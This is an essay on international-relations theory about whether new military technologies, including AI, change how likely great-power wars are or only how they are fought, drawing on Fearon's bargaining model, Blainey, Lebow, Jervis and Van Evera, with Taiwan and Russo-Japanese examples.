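# Whether new military technologies change the likelihood of great-power war or only its conduct

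## What it means to say a weapon makes war more likely

A great-power war has at least one of the leading military powers of its day on each side, as in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 or either world war. Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether new military technology changes how often such wars start or only how states fight them. Many security specialists hold that wars result from politics, territory and resolve (the losses and risk a state will accept to get its way), and that weapons affect little beyond how the wars are fought. Others reply that some technologies affect the decision to fight because they favour the attacker, reduce the expected losses from war, or would make a rival so much stronger in the future that fighting now looks better than waiting.

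The two positions lead to different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster looks at the quarrels between two powers and puts the chance of war at 1 percent a year, or about 26 percent over thirty years. Then one of the powers fields a new weapon. If weapons change only how wars are fought, the forecaster should keep the 1 percent and revise the expected number of dead. If weapons affect the decision to go to war, the forecaster has to revise the 1 percent, and raising it to 2 percent would bring the thirty-year figure to about 45 percent. The estimate could also go down. Many of those who think nuclear weapons changed the likelihood of war think they lowered it.

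Forecasts differ on whether artificial intelligence will make war more likely. RAND, an American research institute, lists six ways AI might contribute to the onset of a war, including shifts in the balance of power and lower costs of aggression. Its researchers think a major war is unlikely to start in any of these ways, because nuclear deterrence and the other restraints on leaders remain in place. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on the race to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. James Fearon, a political scientist and influential theorist of why wars start, argues that a nuclear-armed state will stay too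 dangerous to invade, whoever builds AGI.

### Onset and conduct

War onset is the start of a war between states. The conduct of war is what happens after that, including the methods and pace of the fighting, how long it lasts, how many people die, who wins, and whether it escalates. People often confuse the two when they call a weapon "destabilising" or "dangerous", but wars can become rarer and more intense at the same time. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compared two periods of European history using the political scientist Jack Levy's catalogue of wars. Great powers fought one another 20 times between 1648 and 1789, or about 0.14 wars a year, and four times between 1815 and 1913, or 0.04 a year. Yet battle deaths per country per year of fighting were, on average, more than twelve times higher in the later wars. Four wars are a small sample, and much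 besides weaponry changed between the periods, so these figures don't show what effect technology had.

A technology can also change the conduct of a war without changing its likelihood, or the reverse. Leaders decide whether to go to war based on what they expect from it, so a weapon whose effects surprise everyone can transform how a war is fought but cannot have affected the chance of its starting. A weapon still in development, on the other hand, may bring on a war that both sides fight entirely with older arms. The two effects can even go in opposite directions. Fearon mentions medical advances that lower casualty rates. These make a given war less terrible and, for that reason, might make wars more frequent.

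Escalation is hard to classify as a matter of either the likelihood of war or its conduct. If a great power attacks a small neighbour and a second great power joins in, the small war has escalated, but a great-power war has also begun. It makes most sense to count this as onset. Someone who grants that new weapons affect "only escalation" may therefore have conceded much of the claim that they change the likelihood of great-power war.

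### Motive, opportunity and timing

"Weapons do not cause war" can deny several different claims. One is that a weapon gives two states their only reason to fight. Another is that it makes an existing motive worth acting on, leading to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. A third is that it determines when an already likely war begins. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explicitly separates motive from action. He argues that for an AI race to produce a war, something must first make leaders more interested in using force, and then deterrence must fail, meaning that they decide force is a good idea given its likely consequences and risks.

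Some of these claims fit the 1904 war between Russia and Japan better than others. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes how the two governments were at odds over Korea and Manchuria and exchanged proposals through 1903 without agreement. No weapon created that dispute. But Japan had spent the previous decade reforming, training and equipping its forces, and it is hard to imagine its cabinet choosing war against Russia without that preparation. Even so, when the imperial council met on 4 February 1904, the army's chief of staff put the chance of victory at only fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately. Someone who denies that weapons caused this war is right about the motive, but the denial looks much weaker as a claim about whether Japan could act on that motive, or when.

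It is hard to find a clear case of a state using force solely because of a weapon. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 comes close, because Israel was acting against a weapon that Iraq might later build. But the two states were already enemies, and the reactor would have alarmed Israel far less if it had belonged to a friendlier state. The sceptics' slogan is therefore probably strongest as a claim about motive.

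A weapon that brings a war forward also raises the overall likelihood of war, because disputes sometimes lapse before anyone fights over them. Governments fall, alliances shift, and disputed provinces lose their value. If a dispute has a 5 percent chance of fading away in any given year, a war that would otherwise have come in ten years has about a 40 percent chance of never happening. A weapon that pulls the decision forward to this year removes that chance.

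### The bargaining model of war

To say more exactly whether leaders act on a motive, one needs an account of the choice they face. The standard one is the bargaining model that Fearon set out in 1995. It starts from the observation that both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence a war ends in, because they would have avoided the deaths and the expense. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, as well as why fighting might look attractive to a leader.

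Suppose two states, A and B, both want something, such as a stretch of territory. Its total value is 1, and a deal would give A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting also makes A lose cA and B lose cB, both measured as fractions of the stake. On average, war is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any share larger than p − cA to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means x must be smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width, cA + cB, equals the combined losses from fighting.

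Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth a tenth of the stake. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. A new technology could change this in more than one way.

| | A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Bargaining range | Width |
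|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| War becomes half as costly | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.1 |
| A becomes stronger | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 |

If war brings smaller losses to both sides, the range of deals they both prefer to fighting narrows from both ends, because each side has a better alternative to any given deal. Greater strength for A shifts the whole range in A's favour without changing its width, so a sudden gain in strength need not lead A to attack. If A held 0.6 of the territory before the change, and war is now worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B, A prefers war to what it has, but B does far better to hand over another tenth and keep 0.3 than to fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points out that in models of this kind a fully informed B always prefers conceding enough to satisfy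 A over fighting, however large the concession, so long as fighting involves some loss. A weapon that only makes one side stronger therefore changes who gets what, but not necessarily the odds of war. Fearon draws the same conclusion, though he cautions that the probability of war is wholly independent of the balance of power only in a very simple model. The conclusion also concerns a shift that has already happened, and may not hold for one that both sides can see coming.

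The model measures the losses from war relative to the value of the stake. If both states come to care twice as much about the territory, the same casualties weigh half as much against it, and the range narrows from 0.2 to 0.1, just as it would if a new weapon had halved the casualties. Because resolve and weaponry affect the same number, the model does not favour either side of the argument about technology. Anyone who accepts that greater resolve makes war more likely has some reason to accept that reducing the losses from war does too.

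Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that a bargaining range exists. First, there must be a true probability that one side would win, and both states must know this even if their estimates differ. Second, leaders must not enjoy gambling with the survival of their states. If they dislike such gambles, the uncertainty of a war's outcome also makes war less attractive. Third, the states must be able to divide the stake, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. None of these assumptions seems outlandish. The model is more seriously restricted by treating each state as a single rational actor. This leaves out leaders whose biases make them misjudge the losses from war, and leaders who collect the gains while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. Fearon considers the second kind very important in practice,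 and excludes them only to see how much he can explain without them.

### Why a narrow range might be dangerous

The width of the range matters because governments rely on guesses. Two fully informed states would find a deal in a range 0.02 wide as surely as in one 0.2 wide. But suppose a mediator aims for the middle of the range, 0.6, and misses by 0.08, proposing 0.68. At the original costs, the proposal falls inside the range and both sides accept it. Once the costs have halved, the top of the range is 0.65, and B would rather fight than accept 0.68.

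Fearon's working hypothesis is that war becomes more likely as the set of agreements that both sides prefer to attacking gets smaller. In a footnote he calls this "something of a conjecture" that he believes will hold across a broad range of models. He cites a theorem that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983, about a buyer and a seller who each hide what the good is worth to them. He reads it as suggesting that hidden information prevents more bargains when there is less to gain from making one.

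The caution is justified, because one can easily construct a case where the conjecture holds and another where it fails. Suppose A makes a single demand that B must either accept or fight over, as in Fearon's 1995 article. A's chance of winning is 0.6 and its own cost of war is 0.1. A does not know B's cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. A's best demand is 0.65, which B accepts whatever its true cost. Asking for more would gain A a little if B accepted, but would risk a war worth only 0.5 to A. Now suppose a new technology lowers each side's cost by 0.05 and leaves A just as unsure about B's, so that A's cost is 0.05 and B's is between 0 and 0.1. A's best demand becomes 0.625, and the chance that B fights rises from zero to one in four.

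If A had instead started out twice as unsure, placing B's cost anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the initial chance of war would have been one in four. If the technology then halved all of these figures, including the spread of A's doubt, the chance would stay at one in four even though the bargaining range had narrowed. In this set-up, the chance of war depends on the size of the bargaining range relative to the uncertainty. The worrying case is a technology that lowers the cost of war but leaves rivals uncertain about each other. Knowing only that it lowers the cost is not enough to say how much the risk of war will rise, or whether it will.

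### Why bargaining fails

In the model, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, so explaining war means explaining why rational leaders would fail to reach one. Fearon considers two explanations convincing.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not. It is an obstacle to a settlement mainly because each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows rather than share it. A state that exaggerates its willingness to fight may get a better deal, and a state that reveals its war plans may lose the war. Since words alone are not convincing, leaders turn to signals that a bluffer would not dare to send, such as mobilising troops, but these signals carry their own risk of war.

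Russia and Japan had this problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. As a rough illustration, suppose the Russians gave Japan one chance in ten, and war would have brought each side losses worth a tenth of what was at issue. Japan would then have demanded at least 0.4 of the stake, and Russia would have conceded no more than 0.2. The two sides could not see a deal that both would accept, although some deals would have been better for both than war. Japan could not solve this by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of a relatively untested army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

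New weapons plausibly make it harder for states to agree on how a war would go, because they have been used in few past wars. Fearon accepts that two general staffs with the same facts may well disagree about what an unfamiliar technology will do in battle, but he attributes this to the limits of human reasoning and excludes it from his strictly rational explanations. The distinction matters little for estimating the risk of war, since conflicting estimates, whatever their cause, hide the range of settlements both sides would prefer to fighting.

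A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Both sides may know all the facts and see a bargain that each prefers to war, but they also see that one of them will have reason to break it and that no higher authority can enforce it. Powell thinks the theory of war had relied too heavily on private information, and his best example is Britain in the 1930s. If uncertainty had been the only problem, the risk of war should have fallen as Britain learned what Hitler wanted. Instead, the British grew more willing to fight as they grew more certain of his aims. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him. Such cases lead Powell to look for causes of war that operate even under full information, and commitment problems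 are his main candidate.

He also argues that they underlie another explanation for war, that some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon had accepted this explanation in principle but found it weak. Two claimants could avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots for the throne, with odds that match their chances of winning one, but nothing would hold the loser to the result.

Commitment problems lead to two kinds of attack that are often confused; the United States' 2002 National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for both. A state makes a preemptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to strike and sees an advantage in going first. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the usual example. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff,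 neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, as Israel did at Osirak. The rival may never plan to attack. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, because the rising state cannot commit itself not to use its new strength in negotiations. He judges preventive motives to be more common in history than preemptive ones, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

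A weapon affects the temptation to launch preemptive and preventive attacks differently. The temptation to preempt depends on forces already in service and on how much a few hours or days of warning are worth, so the signs of danger are alerts and mobilisations during a crisis. States considering preventive attack rely on a forecast, which may run years ahead and may be wrong. Mueller calls preventive attack the pathway to conflict most relevant to the AGI race, and he argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress matter more for stability than the rival's actual pace.

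## The view that politics, territory and resolve start wars

Sceptics about the role of weapons argue that states fight over political stakes, such as a province, a throne or their rank among other states, and that these stakes usually existed before the weapons of the day. In their view, leaders choose war deliberately, according to how much they want the stake and what they will risk for it. They conclude that a new weapon changes how a war is fought but not whether leaders choose it. History offers a good deal of support for their claims about stakes and choice, but it is much less clear that their conclusion about weapons follows.

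Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the US government on arms control in the 1980s, argued in *Weapons Don't Make War* that policy shapes strategy and gives weapons their meaning, and that military technology is only one of many instruments of defence policy. In *Weapons for Strategic Effect*, Gray (2001) argued that the forms of war change with technology and with political and social organisation, but the motives stay the same. He took those motives, fear, honour and interest, from the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, and thought that eighty years of modern scholarship had added nothing of note to the list. If these motives create the demand for arms, a treaty that limits only arms does not remove the cause of war, and for that reason Gray thought the arms control efforts of the 1920s and 1930s were misguided. The political scientist Keir Lieber has defended a related view with case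 studies of particular weapons.

Gray also insists that the nature of war cannot change. He defines war as organised violence for political ends, so anything with a different nature would not be war. The claim is true only by definition, and it has no bearing on how often wars start. Gray accepts that war could one day end without its nature having changed.

Martin van Creveld, an Israeli military historian, makes a similar argument in *War and Technology* (2007), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. In his account, technology made armies larger and faster, extended their reach and spread war to the sea and the air. An army of 1918 would have easily defeated one of 1914. Yet until 1945 war remained a violent contest in which each side reacted to the other, and an instrument of politics. Van Creveld adds that technical superiority rarely lasts, because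 enemies capture weapons and copy them. That is a good reason to doubt that a new weapon will decide a long war, but it can also give a state a reason to attack before it loses its advantage.

Van Creveld and Gray both make an exception for nuclear weapons. Van Creveld thinks they changed even the nature of war, because the winner could no longer count on surviving, and he credits them with the disappearance of large-scale war between the states that have them. Gray concedes less, writing that nuclear weapons induced caution and that when they denied the superpowers the option of a great war, strategists looked for ways to fight limited ones. If nuclear weapons removed the option of great war, they affected whether great powers go to war, and the sceptics can claim only that other weapons have not done so.

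### What states have fought about

In *Peace and War* (1991), the Canadian political scientist Kalevi Holsti sorted 177 wars and armed interventions between 1648 and 1989 by what the leaders of the time were fighting over. Territory recurs throughout, but the other issues change. Up to 1714 rulers also fought over dynastic claims, and for the next century over commerce and navigation. Between 1815 and 1914 national unification and liberation became more important. After 1945 Holsti found a nearly even split between national liberation, territory, and disputes over what sort of government a country should have.

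Sorting wars this way takes a lot of judgement. Holsti writes that Russia fought the Crimean War to protect fellow Orthodox Christians, free Wallachia and Moldavia, and gain strategic territory, while Britain and France fought for the balance of power. Another historian could easily weigh these motives differently, and the balance of power is difficult for the sceptics to count as evidence for their view because it depends partly on who has which weapons. Holsti also includes Germany's takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939, although nobody fired a shot, on the grounds that Hitler would have fought if the Czechs had resisted.

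Richard Ned Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) counts the motives for wars instead of the issues in dispute. It covers wars between states from 1648 to 2008 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one great power or a state rising towards that rank. Lebow used histories and documents to work out who started each war and why. Of the 94 wars, he attributes 62 to standing, meaning a state's honour and rank in the eyes of others, 19 to security, 11 to revenge, 8 to material interest and 7 to other motives. The total exceeds 94 because some wars had several motives. Where historians disagreed, Lebow tried to favour explanations that competed with his own, so he counts the First World War under security as well as standing, although he thinks standing mattered more. In *Why Nations Fight* (2012), he concludes that the desire for esteem has been the principal cause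 of war across the centuries.

Other scholars have interpreted some of the same wars very differently. Lebow attributes 21 of the 24 nineteenth-century wars in his data to the pursuit of standing, whereas Taylor saw preventive motives behind all the great-power wars from 1848 onwards. Only a few wars belong to both sets, but Lebow evidently attributes some of these to pride and Taylor to fear.

Even a perfect count of motives would not settle whether weapons matter, because Lebow's coding has no category for them. Suppose a king seizes a province for glory, but only because new artillery has made its fortress easy to take. Lebow would code the war under standing, as he would if the artillery had made no difference. He would code an attack to stop a rival from building a new weapon under security, along with wars started from any other fear. By his coding, the 19 security wars are therefore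 a rough upper limit on how many began mainly from fear of what a rival would become. That is one war in five, which is evidence against the view that most wars start this way. But that share does not limit how often a weapon made some other motive worth acting on.

Lebow's figures on the frequency of war pose another problem for this view. He estimates that great powers spent 95 percent of the years from 1500 to 1700 at war, 71 percent of the eighteenth century, and 29 percent of the period from 1815 to 1914. Yet standing was a leading motive in every century he studied, so something else must have made war less frequent. Lebow attributes the long decline to ideas. Governments learned that trade can enrich both sides, they began to seek security collectively, and in the twentieth century conquest gradually stopped winning them admiration. He may well be right, but this is an argument about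 whether war still gets leaders what they want, and weapons can affect that too.

The targets that aggressors picked also suggest that motive only partly explains their wars. Of the 21 wars that Lebow says dominant powers began, 12 were against weak states and 4 against declining ones. He describes such opponents as soft targets, which offered glory with few losses. The wish for glory may explain why these states wanted a war, but their estimates of who would lose are needed to explain whom they attacked.

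### Why neighbours fight

The sceptics have a firmer case on territory, because many disputes over land have outlasted several generations of weapons. Poast (2021), in *This Land Is No Longer Your Land*, cites a review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans in which 85 percent of fatal military conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue. He adds that territorial disputes are more likely than other disputes to turn violent.

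States also tend to fight their neighbours. Fearon cites a standard data set covering 1816 to 1980, in which 59 of 67 interstate wars (88 percent) were between countries that shared a border or lay within 150 miles of each other by water. The share seems to have been slightly higher for wars between major powers in earlier centuries. Most pairs of countries are much farther apart, so neighbours fight far more often than they would if distance made no difference.

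This pattern has two main explanations. One is that neighbours have land to argue about. Vasquez (1995), in *Why Do Neighbors Fight*, complains that peace researchers had long ignored the link between borders and war because they assumed that being close only gave states the opportunity to fight. Vasquez thinks the cause is territory itself, and in earlier work traced this to an innate human sense of territoriality. The other explanation is that distance makes attacking harder. Before it can fight, an army that has to cross an ocean needs ships, supplies and bases that the defender doesn't need.

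If expense is the explanation, long-range wars should have become more common as transport became cheaper. Fearon finds that they did from the sixteenth century to 1900, as European states fought more and more outside Europe. He expects such wars became much rarer in the twentieth century, which does not fit the explanation. Vasquez points to an unpublished study by Charles Gochman, in which neighbours accounted for a larger share of wars after 1870 than between 1815 and 1869, even though steamships and railways were making distance matter less. Fearon replies that the later period had many more weak states, which cannot send armies far whatever the technology, and that he does not know whether Gochman allowed for this.

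A better test would separate neighbours with a disputed border from neighbours without one. If territory explains why neighbours fight, those with a settled border should fight hardly more often than distant countries do. If reach explains it, they should still fight noticeably more often, and distant countries should seldom fight even when they claim the same land. The two explanations may also work together. Britain and Argentina fought in 1982 over who owned the Falkland Islands, a dispute that no weapon created, but without an ocean-going navy Britain could not have answered the Argentine landing with a war. Fearon accepts that neighbours may have more to disagree about, but thinks technology must still be part of the explanation. That seems the most reasonable view of the evidence, so the sceptics cannot attribute the 88 percent to territory alone.

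### Do leaders choose their wars?

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the international wars since 1700 and concluded that no wars are accidental, although leaders often don't intend a war to be as long or bloody as it becomes, or to lose it. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) applies this conclusion to the United States and China. American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. Both incidents killed people, but neither brought the two countries close to war. Pottinger and Turpin argue that a government that already wants to fight can use a mishap as a pretext, but that the mishap cannot be the cause of the war.

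In *Wars are not accidents*, Lin-Greenberg (2024) makes the slightly weaker claim that truly inadvertent wars are rare. He finds few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' approval, and several of leaders who held back when provoked. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States chose not to retaliate after Soviet troops shot down one of its spy planes. In April 2024, Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel, but the two states avoided a full-scale war at the time.

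Not everyone agrees. StratNews Global's *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait* summarises the China specialist Joel Wuthnow's argument that the most likely danger facing China, Taiwan and the United States is a war of chance, set off by miscalculation. Lebow disagrees with Blainey about the largest wars of the past. He identifies nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers, and attributes about 90 percent of the casualties of great-power conflict to them. In six of the nine, the state that started the fighting had hoped for a short war against an isolated and weaker opponent, but others then joined in. Russia, for example, ended up in the Crimean War because it did not take seriously the possibility that Britain and France would fight for the Ottoman Empire.

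Blainey and Lebow disagree less than they seem to. In each of those six cases, every government that entered the war decided to enter it, as Blainey would expect, but the first attacker had not chosen the general war that resulted. Lebow's point matters more for the likelihood of great-power war, because it means that the danger depends on how leaders estimate the risk of outside intervention as well as on how badly they want to fight.

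The sceptics' premise that leaders always choose war deliberately is one of the better reasons to doubt their conclusion that weapons do not help explain why wars start. A leader who thinks before attacking will want to know whether the war can succeed and what losses to expect, and the answers depend partly on the weapons each side has.

Those who hold this view would do better to argue that leaders hardly calculate at all, and Lebow's research gives them some evidence. The states that started eight of the nine largest wars lost them, as did about two-thirds of the states that have started wars since 1945. Lebow blames wishful thinking, anger and the pursuit of honour, which a leader can only win by taking risks. In 1914 the men around the Austro-Hungarian emperor wanted war with Serbia whatever the consequences. A change in the military odds might make no difference to people with that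 much resolve.

Still, leaders who ignored the odds entirely would not have picked weak opponents so consistently. Most leaders seem more likely to misjudge the odds than to ignore them, and a false belief about weapons can influence a decision as much as a true one. According to Pottinger and Turpin, Vladimir Putin was so sure of Russian superiority in February 2022 that many of his commanders learned of the invasion of Ukraine only days before it began, and units on the border carried only a few days' rations. He badly overestimated his army's strength, and that estimate was surely one of the reasons he attacked.

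### Taiwan: an old claim and a new capability

A motive that stays the same for decades cannot explain, on its own, why war comes in one year and not in another. Blainey notes that rivals can live with tension for generations without fighting. Beijing's claim to Taiwan, for example, dates in its present form from 1949, when the Communists won the Chinese civil war and Chiang Kai-shek's government withdrew to the island. Beijing has maintained the claim for the 77 years since without invading.

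Beijing's capacity to act has grown. In 1949 the Communists had a large army but almost no way to get it across the strait. Pottinger and Turpin describe China's more recent military build-up as the most comprehensive by any nation in peacetime since the Second World War, with particular gains in missiles, bombers and warships. By 2024 Taiwan's defence budget was about a tenth of China's published budget. Pottinger and Turpin think the strongest deterrent to Beijing is the possibility that the United States would intervene in time to save the island.

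As a rough illustration, suppose that Beijing would invade Taiwan in any year in which its leaders thought success likely, and that with the forces of the 1950s there was a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that they would think so. If modern forces raise that chance to 1 in 50, the yearly risk of war is twenty times higher, though the motive is the same. Without the claim to Taiwan, the risk would be close to zero in both periods, however good the ships. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the claim or the capability is the "real" cause, since each raises the risk only when the other is present.

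A sceptic could answer that Beijing's motive has changed. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said in October 2022 that Beijing had decided the status quo was no longer acceptable and wanted unification on a much faster timeline. If so, greater resolve might explain the greater danger, but resolve may itself grow with capability. Pottinger and Turpin observe that America's defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and others go back to the 1950s, and that Beijing worries about them far more now than when it was weak. They infer that it sees the treaties less as a threat than as an obstacle to its ambitions. China claimed Taiwan long before it had a modern navy, but the claim may have become urgent only once it had one.

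A more serious objection is that China's new capability comes from money, shipyards and training as well as from technology, so Taiwan is mostly an example of a shift in the balance of power. In the bargaining model, a state that grows stronger should get a better deal, and war does not necessarily follow. But Taipei would find such a deal very hard to rely on. If it accepted Beijing's rule in return for a promise of autonomy, and gave up its own forces, it could not hold Beijing to the promise. This commitment problem could prevent a settlement even if both governments agreed about who would win a war.

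### Blainey's theory and the way back in for weapons

Blainey's work fits awkwardly with the view that political motives start wars. A Hoover Institution commentary notes that he regards what states want as unimportant, and Lebow quotes him doubting that the desire for territory, markets or ideological influence has dominated other war aims, even within one generation. His own explanation is that war starts when "two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Why Do We Have Wars*, 2022), and that peace depends on their agreeing about it, whatever their quarrel.

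In Fearon's bargaining model, if state A puts its own chance of winning at pA and state B puts A's chance at pB, they can find no deal once pA − pB is greater than cA + cB, the combined cost of fighting. If war would cost each side a tenth of the stake, their estimates can differ by up to 0.2 and they can still settle.

Suppose both sides give A an even chance of winning, and A then acquires a new weapon. A believes the weapon raises its chance to 0.8, while B, which has never seen it used, estimates 0.55. The gap is 0.25, and they fight. If A had demonstrated the weapon convincingly, B would also have put A's chance at 0.8 and would have made a large concession instead of fighting. A failed demonstration would also have kept the peace, by bringing A's estimate down to B's. A weapon can also lead to war by reducing the losses each side expects from fighting. A disagreement of 0.15 does not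 lead to war when each side expects to lose a tenth of the stake, but it does when each expects to lose only a twentieth.

Blainey's theory allows for new weapons to make war more likely. He wrote of leaders' hopes for a quick and successful war that "anything which increases that optimism is a cause of war", and a new weapon can clearly increase it. Military strength also comes first among the seven factors that he thinks shape leaders' estimates. The others, which include how outside powers will behave and whether the country is united, have little to do with weapons, so Blainey could consistently hold that technology is seldom decisive. He could also still reject arms races as an explanation of war, because two states that build the same weapons at the same pace may agree about their relative strength throughout.

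Under this theory, a new weapon can also make war less likely if it makes the probable result clearer or reduces both sides' optimism. The most dangerous weapons would be those whose effects are hardest to judge from outside. A government could reduce the danger by showing its rival what a new weapon can do, but it may be unwilling to because the rival would use the information to prepare. Japan could not explain its war plans to Russia in 1904 for the same reason.

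## Offense-defense theory: how an advantage to attackers could cause war

Offense-defense theory gives weapons a larger role in causing war than Blainey's theory does. It holds that war becomes more likely when attacking gets easier compared with defending, even between states that agree about the likely winner and are both content to keep what they have. The offense-defense balance is how much better or worse it is to attack than to be attacked, given technology and geography. Scholars have never agreed on how to measure it.

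### The security dilemma

The most influential statement of the theory is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. It starts with a story from Rousseau about a group of hunters. If they all stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but a hunter who suspects that another may lose patience will go after the rabbit himself, and the others may suspect that he will.

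States have a harder version of this problem. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors. It also faces the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. But before the First World War, a British navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

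The dilemma is most severe for states that would not survive a surprise attack by a neighbour they had trusted. These states have reason to arm early and perhaps to strike early, while states that could survive such an attack can wait when a neighbour's intentions are unclear. For Jervis, technology matters because it affects how much a state risks by waiting.

He separates two questions about the balance. One is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose that 50 cents is enough, and that forces bought for defence could also be used to attack. If one state adds $100 million of forces, its rival answers with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the race fades out after they have spent about $200 million in total. If it takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, every response is larger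 than the last, and the race goes on until one state runs short of money.

The other question is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait and absorb the other side's attack. This matters most in a crisis. Missiles in the open and bombers on exposed airfields are dangerous because their owner may lose them by waiting, whereas warships in a well-protected harbour can safely stay there. A bomber that is easy to shoot down only after take-off gives neither side a reason to attack first, because it is safe on the ground.

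Geography has similar effects. Oceans, mountains and empty buffer zones slow attackers, and governments have sometimes tried to create similar obstacles. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for an army to cross the border in either direction. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so that neither could easily attack the other across the ocean.

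Jervis adds that it matters whether a state's neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening anyone. He combines this distinction with the offense-defense balance to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive forces look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | Some mutual fear, but states can often all be fairly secure |
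| Defensive and offensive forces look different | Peaceful states can arm without threatening others, but aggression may pay | Safest |

Jervis thinks that most periods of history most closely resemble a world where offensive and defensive forces look alike but defenders have the advantage. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, doubts that a defensive advantage is as reassuring as this suggests. If defence is more effective, every state will adopt defensive forces, including those that hope to expand later, so adopting them is weak evidence of a state's intentions. A government that wants to prove its good faith then has to make much larger concessions.

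### Van Evera's routes to war

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) developed the theory into a list of ten ways easy conquest raises the risk of war. Most obviously, attackers lose less and succeed more often, which tempts even fairly moderate governments into aggression. Easy conquest also makes frightened states expand, because their existing borders are hard to hold and they want mountains, raw materials or more distance from their enemies. And they resist their rivals' gains more fiercely, since a rival that takes one province can use it to take the next.

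Easy conquest also makes changes in military strength more alarming. Suppose a state has twice its neighbour's forces, but a surprise attack would leave it with only half as many as its neighbour. If conquest requires three times the defender's forces, neither state could conquer the other before or after the attack, so the reversal matters little. If conquest requires only one and a half times the defender's forces, the state could conquer its neighbour before the attack but could be conquered after it, so both sides have a reason to attack preemptively. If the reversal would come from the neighbour's faster growth over ten years, the declining state has a reason to attack preventively.

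An advantage to attackers could also cause war by changing how governments conduct diplomacy. When small gains matter a great deal, governments are more tempted by a fait accompli, in which they seize something without warning and dare the other side to respond. This may work better than quiet talks, but the government that tries it cannot back down without humiliation, and its rival has more reason to fight because it has lost something important. Negotiation also settles fewer disputes. Cheating on an agreement brings greater rewards, so each side demands stricter inspection, and each bargains harder over terms that might leave it slightly behind.

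Governments also keep more secrets when a leak could be fatal. Secrecy makes surprise attacks easier, and it can lead a rival to underestimate its opponent and start a war it expects to win, as in Blainey's theory. It can also hurt the government that keeps the secret, because if only a handful of officials know about a plan, nobody else can point out its mistakes.

Van Evera thinks that these effects reinforce themselves, because states that favor attacking buy more offensive forces. He allows that easy conquest also makes war less likely in one way, because states come to each other's aid more readily when each knows it may be next. He judges that the other effects outweigh this one, but listing the effects doesn't show which are larger.

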